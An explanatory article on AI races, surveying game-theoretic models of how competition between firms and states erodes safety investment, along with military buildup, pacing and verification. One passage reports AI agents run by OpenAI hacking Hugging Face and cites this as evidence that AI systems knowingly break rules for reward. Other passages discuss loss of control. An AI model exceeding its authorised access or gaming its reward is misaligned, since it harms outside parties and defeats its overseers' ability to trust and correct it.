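# How an AI arms race could raise risk: unsafe AI development and military buildup

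## What an AI arms race is and how it could raise risk

An AI arms race is a competition to build or deploy artificial intelligence before rivals do. Analysts have written about such a race since the mid-2010s, usually one between the United States and China. People now use the phrase for almost any contest over AI, military or not.

An arms race in the strict sense is a competitive military buildup in which each side arms in response to the other. Many people who warn of an AI arms race worry instead that companies or governments in a hurry will build systems that nobody can control. It is clearer to use "AI race" for any competition in which firms or states gain by developing or deploying AI before their rivals, and to keep "arms race" for the military case.

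### Three contests under one name

The most visible contest is commercial, with a handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, competing to lead the market for the most capable models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models this as a contest in which arriving early improves a firm's odds of leading but doesn't guarantee it, because customers can switch to a later model. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a firm one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the lead, compared with one third if all three are level.

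Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts a state as racing when it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before others do. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. It hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Official language in Washington has moved toward racing. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and a year later the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt, however, that a race to AGI has begun.

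Armed forces are also competing to put AI into use. In a January memorandum (US Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He ordered the department's AI office to measure how quickly its leading projects deploy AI, and to arrange for the forces to receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual explanation for why such a contest spreads, which is that when one country develops a new military AI capability, others feel they must match it quickly to keep the strategic balance. Only this military contest resembles an arms race in the strict sense, and some analysts, including Paul Scharre, deny that it is one.

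Some of these contests may have no possible winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that a race needs a clearly defined goal, and say there is no such thing as a GDP race. A state could in principle win a race to AGI by getting there first, but military competition has no such end point, since a force that is ahead this year has to be ahead next year as well. The contests also affect one another. Hegseth's 30-day rule ties the pace of the armed forces to that of the firms, so a model that a company rushed to market for commercial reasons could be in military use a month later.

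### Development risk and armament risk

Development risk is the chance of serious harm because someone builds or releases AI systems before anyone can make them safe. It can arise even if nobody wants a conflict. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites METR's investigation as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The episode does not prove that competition was to blame, but it illustrates this type of failure, because the developer's own systems did the damage without any weapon or enemy being involved.

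Armament risk is the chance that growing arsenals make war more likely or more destructive. Britain and Germany built battleships against each other from 1897 until the First World War broke out in 1914. This race was dangerous whether or not the ships worked properly. Scholars still disagree about whether arms races and war are generally correlated, so the naval race illustrates what people fear from a buildup but doesn't show how often that fear comes true.

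### Four routes to harm

Competition over AI could lead to harm in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Dividing the risks into only unsafe AI development and military buildup is therefore too coarse for most purposes.

**Unsafe development.** A firm may neglect safety by moving people or chips to other tasks, or it may keep its safety effort the same but improve its models too quickly for that effort to keep up. Gan models the second case. Each firm devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety and chooses only how much to spend on making models more capable, and in the main scenario the danger still rises with speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe the same problem as a gap between the leading firm's capability and a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that current safety knowledge and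 institutions can handle. In their model, there is no risk of disaster below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, all firms face the risk of a common disaster, and a wider gap never lowers that risk and may raise it. Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-seeking firms but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

The outcome people fear most on this route is loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) defines the term slightly more broadly, to include any highly autonomous system whose aims its operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override.

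Rival states may acquire AI-enabled weapons in response to each other. This can create a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps leave the other less secure. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so two governments could look at the same balance of power and both conclude that they would win a war. If war did come, it would be fought with larger arsenals.

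An AI arms race could lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. A state might strike if it expects AI to give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, even if that AI does not exist yet. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war over such fears before, but they also give reasons for doubt in this case. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons.

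Armed forces may put AI into service before it is reliable. Hegseth wrote in his memorandum that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system acts as its designers or users intend. To field AI quickly, he told his department to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that talk of an "AI race" and perceived threats, perhaps inflated by the people selling the tools, may tempt states to bring AI into decisions about war itself. It argues that earlier military technology changed what commanders could do, while AI may also change what they decide to do. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* proposes that armed conflict, including wars between smaller states, makes it more likely that someone deploys AI that is hard to control. It calls this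 the most speculative of its three hypotheses because there is little direct evidence either way.

Two questions distinguish the four routes. Would the danger remain if nobody built any new weapons? Would it remain if weapons programmes went ahead but every AI system did exactly what its operators intended? These questions are a way of organising the routes, not a finding from the literature.

| Route to harm | Remains if nobody builds new weapons? | Remains if every AI does exactly what its operators intend? |
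|---|---|---|
| Unsafe development | Yes | No |
| Arms buildup | No | Yes |
| Preventive attack | Yes | Yes |
| Premature fielding | No | No |

Unsafe development requires a data centre and an AI system that departs from its operators' intentions, but no weapons. An arms buildup requires weapons but not a disobedient AI, because a perfectly obedient weapon still frightens the state it is aimed at. A preventive attack requires neither new weapons nor a disobedient AI, since the attacker can use missiles it already owns and a rival's AI is, if anything, more alarming when it works. Premature fielding requires both new military systems and AI that can depart from its operators' intentions, because an AI that always did what they intended would not be premature.

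The answers depend on how one reads the questions. "Weapons" has to include software that plans or directs fighting, because Hegseth's projects include AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The "no" for an arms buildup covers only the added danger from new weapons, and existing nuclear arsenals would remain as dangerous as they are. People could also use obedient AI to do harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, as a separate catastrophic risk, a group that controls a well-aligned AGI and uses it to dominate everyone else. That danger would also remain after both changes, though it comes from someone winning the race rather than from the race itself.

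A treaty that covered only weapons would not make AI development safer, and states would still have two reasons to fight even if researchers completely solved the technical problem of alignment.

### Three dangers, one of them new

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers for a country that races to AGI: a rival may overtake it, the race may trigger a war, or humanity may lose control of AI. They regard defeat and war as familiar dangers from past arms races, and only loss of control as new.

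Their three dangers only partly match the four routes. Defeat by a rival is not among the routes because the other side would consider it a victory. It matters here mainly as a motive, since fear of losing pushes governments to cut corners or consider striking first. Their category of war includes both the arms buildup and the preventive attack. It also includes much of premature fielding, since one of their worries is that a race would encourage states to hand nuclear decisions to AI. Their third danger corresponds to unsafe development.

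Rendall and colleagues write for readers in international relations, so it makes sense to group every path to war under one heading. But this grouping mixes dangers that better alignment would remove with dangers that would remain. For example, a faulty warning system and a well-founded fear of a rival's lead might both start a war, but engineers can fix only the warning system.

The claim that only loss of control is new seems right for an AI system that resists and outwits the people trying to correct it. The claim is less clear-cut for military automation short of superintelligence, since Rendall and colleagues themselves cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

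### Speed, hazard and shared danger

Arguments about unsafe development lean on a few ideas that are simple enough to state with one number each.

The safety-speed trade-off is the assumption that effort or time spent on safety slows a developer down. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of an AI race, assumes that developers who follow safety procedures pay an extra cost and move more slowly than those who ignore them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which a safe step moves a company forward by 1.0 and an unsafe step by 1.5. The game lasts nine rounds on average, so in a race of that length a company that always takes unsafe steps advances 13.5 units, while one that always takes safe steps advances 9.

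The game's figure of 1.5 is assumed rather than measured. The constraint behind it is real, since safety research, capability research and customer services all draw on the same chips, as Gan notes. But the amounts may be modest. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic that about 6 percent of research compute went to safety, based on best-effort labels for a single week. If the rest went to capability research, a firm that diverted all of its safety compute would have a little over 6 percent more for capability research, which is a long way from a 50 percent gain in speed. Most of the trade-off would have to come from elsewhere, such as holding back a release while testers finish their work. The assumption that safety and speed trade off can also be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the counterargument that alignment researchers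 need advanced models to study and to assist them, in which case slowing AI down would slow safety work too.

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. The total is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months passed safely. The total risk depends on the length of exposure as well as the monthly rate, so a slower path is safer only if it lowers the rate enough to make up for the extra months.

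An externality is harm that one's choice causes to others. *To regulate or not* and *Humans Are More Diverse* assume that the risk of cutting corners falls on the company that cuts them, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. Gan, like Fudenberg and Koh, assumes instead that a disaster at any firm ruins them all. With three labs, each then takes into account only one third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because it ignores its rivals' losses. Even one third is an overestimate, because Gan's calculation leaves out the losses of everyone outside the industry.

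## Why competing developers might give up safety to win

Competition can lead a developer to give up safety even when it would itself lose everything in a disaster. A careful developer may cut corners because a less careful rival would otherwise win, and the rival may reason the same way. The likely result, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, is that every company invests less in safety than it would prefer and keeps roughly the same position in the race. Mathematical models of this process, built by several groups, differ on how dangerous it becomes and when regulation would help, largely because the groups made different assumptions about the prize and about who suffers in a disaster.

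### How a leader gives up safety to stay ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked in *Racing to the Precipice* how careful a team would be if building the first powerful AI gave it a very large advantage. The journal *AI & Society* published the report in 2016, and later papers that model AI races still cite it.

In the model, each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c minus s, builds AI first and avoids disaster with probability s. Adding safety therefore lowers a team's score by the same amount, and only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster.

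A safe success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe AI is as bad for it as a disaster. A team can have enmity in this sense without being hostile, since a firm that only wants the profits also loses something when a competitor gets them.

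Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − d. Its expected payoff would then be about s − d, because success is worth 1 and disaster 0. If the follower holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which gives the follower s(1 − e). The follower holds back as long as

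s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, its lead divided by enmity, or complete safety if its lead is larger than enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses safety of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If enmity rises to 1, the leader chooses 0.3 and the risk is 70 percent. The technology, the lead and the winner are the same in both cases. The leader gives up safety only to deter the follower from trying to overtake it.

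To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to m equally likely. For two teams, a gap of d then has probability density 2(m − d)/m², so narrow leads are more common than wide ones. The risk is 1 − d/e for gaps smaller than e and zero for larger gaps. Multiplying the two and adding up over all gaps from 0 to e gives an average risk of

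e/m − e²/(3m²), as long as m is at least e.

The report's formula for any number of teams reduces to this expression when there are two. When e = m = 1, the average risk is two thirds.

Complete safety always takes away one point, so m measures how widely teams differ in ability relative to that loss. If e stays at 1 and m rises from 1 to 10, the average risk falls from 67 percent to just under 10 percent, because the better team is then usually too far ahead for a rival to catch up by being reckless. As m approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

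### More teams and better information

When every team's capability is public, adding more teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. At e = m = 1, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

Extra teams also raise the risk when no team knows any capability, including its own, but for a different reason. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The cut does harm only if the team wins, and each of n equally careful teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Each extra rival therefore reduces a team's expected loss from cutting safety. The gain and the expected loss are equal at a safety level of m/(en), again capped at 1.

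Armstrong and colleagues also considered a case where each team knows only its own capability. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| What each team knows | Risk at e = 1, m = 1 | Risk at e = 1, m = 2 | Risk at e = 0.5, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cannot tell whether the race is close has to choose one level of safety for all cases, while a leader that sees a rival just behind it knows it has to cut safety. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on the enmity between teams. With private knowledge, only teams of low capability take large risks, so a reckless team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, but with public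 knowledge even a very capable leader takes risks if the runner-up is close.

Private knowledge also creates an exception to the rule that adding teams raises the risk. If m is large, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat a larger field. The exception has little practical value. At e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk only once m exceeds about 3.8, when the risk is already about 5 percent.

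In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the no-knowledge case, since people knew their resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores when they release new models, so today's leading firms are probably closer to the public case. That doesn't make secrecy a good policy. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, and they recommend building trust between teams and merging them, both of which lower the risk in most versions of their model.

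### When regulation does harm

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once. *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han of Teesside University and his co-authors, models a race of many rounds. Developers share some income from intermediate products in each round, and whoever finishes first takes a much larger prize. Cutting corners saves the cost of safety in every round and multiplies a developer's speed by v, which is 1.5 in the main examples. In the main version, it also brings a probability p of a disaster that wipes out only that developer's earnings.

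In this model, 100 developers compete in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better instead of calculating an optimal strategy. Successful habits therefore spread, and Han and his co-authors could compare the habit that spreads with the one that would make developers richest on average.

Suppose the final prize is close and is much larger than the income along the way. Two developers share the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but if both are unsafe, they reach it v times as fast and lose their winnings with probability p. They are therefore better off both being safe than both being unsafe when p is above 1 − 1/v, which is 33 percent at v = 1.5.

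Safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v), which is 78 percent. The factor of 3 comes from the payoffs in mixed pairs, where the unsafe developer takes the whole prize and the safe one gets nothing. Two developers of the same type each get half.

Regulation helps between 33 and 78 percent, where developers cut corners although all of them would gain from being safe. Above 78 percent they are careful anyway, so a safety rule changes nothing. Below 33 percent, the rule would do harm, because it would delay the benefits of AI to avoid a risk that developers are better off taking. With five developers in each race, the lower value stays the same but the upper value rises to 94 percent, because one developer cutting corners is enough to take the prize from everyone else.

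Regulation can do harm in a long race too. When the finish is so distant that income from each round matters more than the prize, developers can become more cautious than is good for them. With the paper's figures and no monitoring, developers as a whole do better by cutting corners on safety if the risk is below 50 percent. But a strategy of starting out safe and then copying one's rival can spread once the risk is above 25 percent. Han and his co-authors conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking when the risk is between 25 and 50 percent.

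The long-race result depends heavily on how the model assigns the risk of disaster. The payoff table applies that risk only to developers that are always unsafe, even though a developer that copies an unsafe rival also cuts corners from the second round onward. In the paper's supplement, a disaster also destroys the rival's earnings. With that change, the gap between 25 and 50 percent disappears, which removes the case for encouraging risk.

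The short-race result depends on the model's definition of welfare, which is the developers' average payoff. Accepting a 33 percent risk might make sense if a disaster means a failed product that its maker pays for. If either developer's disaster ruined both, and the two risks were independent, the same calculation would put the limit at about 18 percent. It would be lower still if the public also suffered. The short-race thresholds do not change when the supplement tests shared disasters, but in that test the damage spreads only to safe competitors, who have already lost the prize to an unsafe rival. The model therefore gives a reason to avoid strict rules where failures mainly harm the firm that causes them, but it gives little guidance on catastrophes.

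Who competes with whom can also matter. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) ran Han's race on networks. When every developer had the same number of rivals, the results barely changed. When a few developers had many connections and most had only a few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer, which reduced the need for regulation. The second kind of network may resemble the wider technology industry, where many small firms deal with a few large ones. The finding is less reassuring for the frontier, where a handful of firms all compete directly with each other.

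### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In Armstrong's model, each added competitor is a new team with its own capability. In practice, a new firm may instead take chips and researchers that existing firms would have used. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies this case. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays the firm's arrival at AGI.

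When the same industry resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Gan reaches a similar result without assuming that total resources are fixed. In Gan's main scenario, where each lab keeps its own computing power, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. These figures are illustrative, but risk also rises with the number of competitors in both Armstrong's and Bueno de Mesquita's models.

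Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some company leaders warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm might support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since they would relieve the pressure on it to keep up.

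The critical number of firms also matters for policy on computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer. When there are few firms, more resources can also lower the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, because each firm can put resources into safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, more resources raise that chance. A government that restricted chips without checking how many firms were competing could therefore make the outcome worse.

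Models differ on how competitors respond when one firm slows down alone. According to UChicago News, if a company can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown.

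### The prisoner's dilemma between states

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines whether the race to AGI has this structure. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives the larger payoff. If either country accelerates, both suffer the same loss, representing the danger of a catastrophe.

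Suppose, for illustration, that arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second is worth 20. Suppose also that a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a 25 percent chance of arriving first, and that each has a 50 percent chance if both choose the same pace. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two sizes of the shared cost.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if the shared cost is 10 | Payoff if the shared cost is 30 |
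|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

With a cost of 10, a country gets 70 by accelerating instead of 60 if its rival stays at the baseline, and 50 instead of 30 if its rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and end up with 50 each, although they could have had 60 each by staying at the baseline. With a cost of 30, a country does better by staying at the baseline if its rival does too. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. It arises when the shared cost exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone, which is 20 in this example.

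Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, since 30 is better than 10. Raising the loss to 1,000 would not change this, because once its rival has accelerated, the country suffers the loss whatever it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about its own model, where the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision. Fear of each other is therefore enough to keep two governments racing, even if both think the race is a terrible idea.

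This conclusion assumes that one accelerating country creates all of the danger, a simplification that Abraham and colleagues say future work could change. If a second racer added to the danger, a country would have to weigh that increase when deciding whether to race. In the example, it would do better to hold back while the other raced if joining raised the shared harm by more than 20. A government that says its restraint would achieve nothing is assuming that joining the race adds little to the risk.

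The dispute over whether the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma is mostly about how large the danger is compared with the prize. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it is a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the best choice for each side as long as it trusts the other to cooperate. Abraham's coordination game has this structure. Katzke and Futerman point out that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which is what makes the prize look large, then racing for it also raises the risk of a great-power war and loss of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. They think advocates of racing overestimate the gains, and they argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

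Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in which the countries collect smaller returns in every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if the slower pace brings better returns in the meantime. Similarly, safe habits in Han's model are harder to sustain when the prize is near. Threatening to accelerate if the other side cheats can help, but only if countries can detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification. Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous concerns what rivals know about each other's capabilities, so it doesn't contradict the case for verification, which would tell them whether the other side is keeping to an agreed pace.

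### How far the assumptions hold

All of these models assume that developers can move faster by neglecting safety. Rendall and colleagues state directly that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for its safety. The assumption is weaker for today's products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) observes that investments in safety are hard to separate from improvements in quality. A model that reliably follows instructions, for example, is both safer and easier to sell. Abraham and colleagues add that haste could cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows a developer down.

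Safety may take as few resources as Anthropic's estimate of its research compute suggests, but Armstrong's model shows why even a small burden can be dangerous. The risk depends on how large that burden is compared with the gaps between competitors. If the leading firms are almost level, a small saving on safety could decide who wins. Evidence that safety takes few resources is therefore reassuring only if the amount is small compared with a typical lead.

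The models also assume that winning brings much more than coming second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes the most extreme case, in which the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage. If governments see coming second as infinitely bad, giving up any amount of safety can look rational. With a less extreme prize, the pressure to give up safety falls quickly. When Gan makes the contest half as sensitive to early arrival, the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 49 percent. Coming second may even have advantages, since a follower can learn from the leader's work. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may be concentrating on using AI widely while the United States tries to build the most advanced models.

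Developers' behaviour depends on what their decision-makers believe about the prize. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* argues that leading figures in the industry appear to believe that winning the race to AGI would decide the fate of humanity. It says that whether they are right makes little difference to competition. If an economist showed that the lead in AI changes hands every few months, the race would not slow unless the people running the companies accepted the finding.

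The last shared assumption is that neither customers nor courts reward safety enough to offset the gains from haste. In each round of Han's model, there is some chance that customers discover a developer's unsafe conduct and refuse its product. This limits corner-cutting in a long race, where the developer depends on its income from each round, but has almost no effect in a short race, where a few rounds of lost sales hardly matter compared with the final prize. Customers can therefore discipline a firm that depends on sales of its current products more easily than one that is betting everything on AGI.

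*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* similarly distinguishes between types of accident. It predicts that fierce competition will make firms invest considerably in preventing many of them, since customers notice when a product fails. But it argues that frontier firms neglect the research needed to understand unlikely catastrophes, work that may serve their long-term interests but does not raise this year's revenue. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites social media as a precedent in which competition failed to protect even the companies' own customers from addictive content.

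The law may not stop developers from giving up safety to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* cites research that compared AI with several other industries and found legal and economic incentives to cut corners on expensive safety standards. The researchers expected that competition law alone would not correct these incentives. Liability also deters less in the worst cases, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Its owners can lose only what they have invested, so beyond that point a larger disaster gives them no further financial reason to be careful.

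## What happens when capability advances faster than safety work

Rapid capability growth can be dangerous even if no developer cuts its safety work, because researchers need time to learn how a new kind of model fails, and companies and governments need time to prepare for it. The remedy is pacing, which means limiting capability growth to a speed that safety work can match. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026.

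A regulator can stop corner-cutting by making every developer follow known safety procedures. That doesn't help if nobody yet knows which procedures the next model will need, which is the problem pacing is meant to address.

### How a gap opens and how slowly it closes

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). Whichever firm is ahead sets the capability frontier. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, which is below 1 and outside the firms' control. When the leading firm develops at full speed, the frontier therefore rises faster than the threshold by 1 − g per period. The hazard rate depends on the size of the gap between them.

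Suppose, for illustration, that g is 0.4 and the hazard rate is 0.02 times the gap. The firms start level with the threshold and race for five periods. The gap grows by 0.6 each period, from 0 to 3, so it averages 1.5 over the race. The accumulated hazard is 0.02 × 1.5 × 5 = 0.15, and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14 percent.

Now suppose both firms pause. Their existing models are still more capable than anyone knows how to handle, and the threshold will take 3/0.4 = 7.5 periods to catch up. The average gap is again 1.5, so the pause adds a risk of about 20 percent. This is more than the risk from the race that made the pause necessary, because the pause lasts longer.

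The alternatives are worse. If the firms slowed to 0.4, the speed of safety work, the gap would stay at 3 and the same 7.5 periods would carry a risk of 36 percent. If they raced on, the gap would widen to 7.5 and the risk would be about 55 percent. (All three figures assume that the firms got through the first five periods without a disaster.)

On these numbers, it is better to slow down early, because the total hazard from racing and then waiting for safety to catch up grows with the square of the time spent racing. Racing for five periods leads to a total risk of 31 percent, compared with 9 percent for half as long and 78 percent for twice as long.

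The illustration depends on safety work continuing at the same speed during a pause. If researchers needed new, stronger models to make progress, a pause would also slow the rise of the threshold. In the extreme case, the threshold would stop rising, the gap would stay at 3, and the firms would face a hazard of 6 percent a period for as long as they waited.

### When firms would pace themselves

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, a firm's profits grow as its own capability increases and shrink as its rival's does. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

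In the simplest case, the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as the frontier passes the threshold. In this example, g stays at 0.4, a firm's own progress at full speed adds 10 percentage points a period to its profit growth, and a rival's progress at full speed subtracts 5.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by 0.6 × (10 − 5) = 3 points a period, which is worth the danger to them if the hazard is below 3 percent a period. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 0.6 × 10 = 6 points of growth, because the rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 6 percent.

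An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem gives three regions, which in this example are as follows.

| Hazard per period | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 3% to 6% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 6% | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

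Between 3 and 6 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, but they can still get stuck in a race because neither wants to slow down alone. The two cutoffs differ only because each firm is worse off when its rival makes progress.

When the hazard is below 3 percent per period, the firms race because the danger is small compared with their profits, though it may still be large for everyone else. A hazard of 2.9 percent per period gives a 25 percent chance of disaster within ten periods. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses, but note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered society's losses.

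Faster safety progress closes the gap sooner and makes pacing more attractive. If g rises from 0.4 to 0.7 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 3 and 6 percent to 1.5 and 3 percent, because firms now give up less growth by pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety work moves almost as fast as capability.

Capability can also get so far ahead of safety that firms no longer choose to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other pause only if this gap is small enough. Otherwise they keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean losing too much growth and being exposed to danger for too long.

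### What hidden capabilities do to restraint

Firms often have stronger models internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly stops pacing can then race for the whole delay before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it never catches up.

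A pacing arrangement can survive longer delays when the hazard is higher. In the example above, with firms that discount future profits by 10 percent a period, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about eight periods when the hazard is 4.5 percent and about two when it is 3.5 percent. Above 6 percent, pacing is possible with any delay, and below 3 percent it is impossible however short the delay.

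Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having an evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Their conclusion fits cases of moderate danger well, but it gives no reason to expect that openness alone would restrain firms that consider the danger small.

### Trust when nobody can restart

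At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what makes such coordination difficult.

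In one scenario, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Only pushing the frontier forward creates danger, so the danger ends once both have stopped. These assumptions fit the fear that training the next AI model will go wrong. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead assumes that existing models stay dangerous during a pause, which fits the fear that models already in use will go wrong.

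If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends, provided that the hazard eventually outweighs the gain from going further. It ends no later than the point where, for a firm level with its rival, the proportional increase in profits from another step no longer exceeds the added hazard. Either firm can safely stop there because it knows the other will see this and stop too. In some equilibria, one firm stops earlier and the other continues alone for a while before also stopping short of that limit. Competition can still carry the technology beyond the point where a monopolist would have stopped.

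The outcome can be much worse if news travels slowly. A firm that stops first makes no progress while its rival continues, and the danger lasts until the rival finds out. If the average delay is too long (more than 15 periods in Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example), there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The firms could still coordinate on stopping, but nothing guarantees it.

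Distrust is more harmful than delay because it can remove the good equilibrium altogether. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. With an average delay of two periods, the formulas and parameters in *Racing to Ruin* give these results:

- If the chance that the rival is rational is below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
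- Between 9 and 17 percent, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible.
- Above 17 percent, immediate stopping is still possible and endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 percent, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4 percent.

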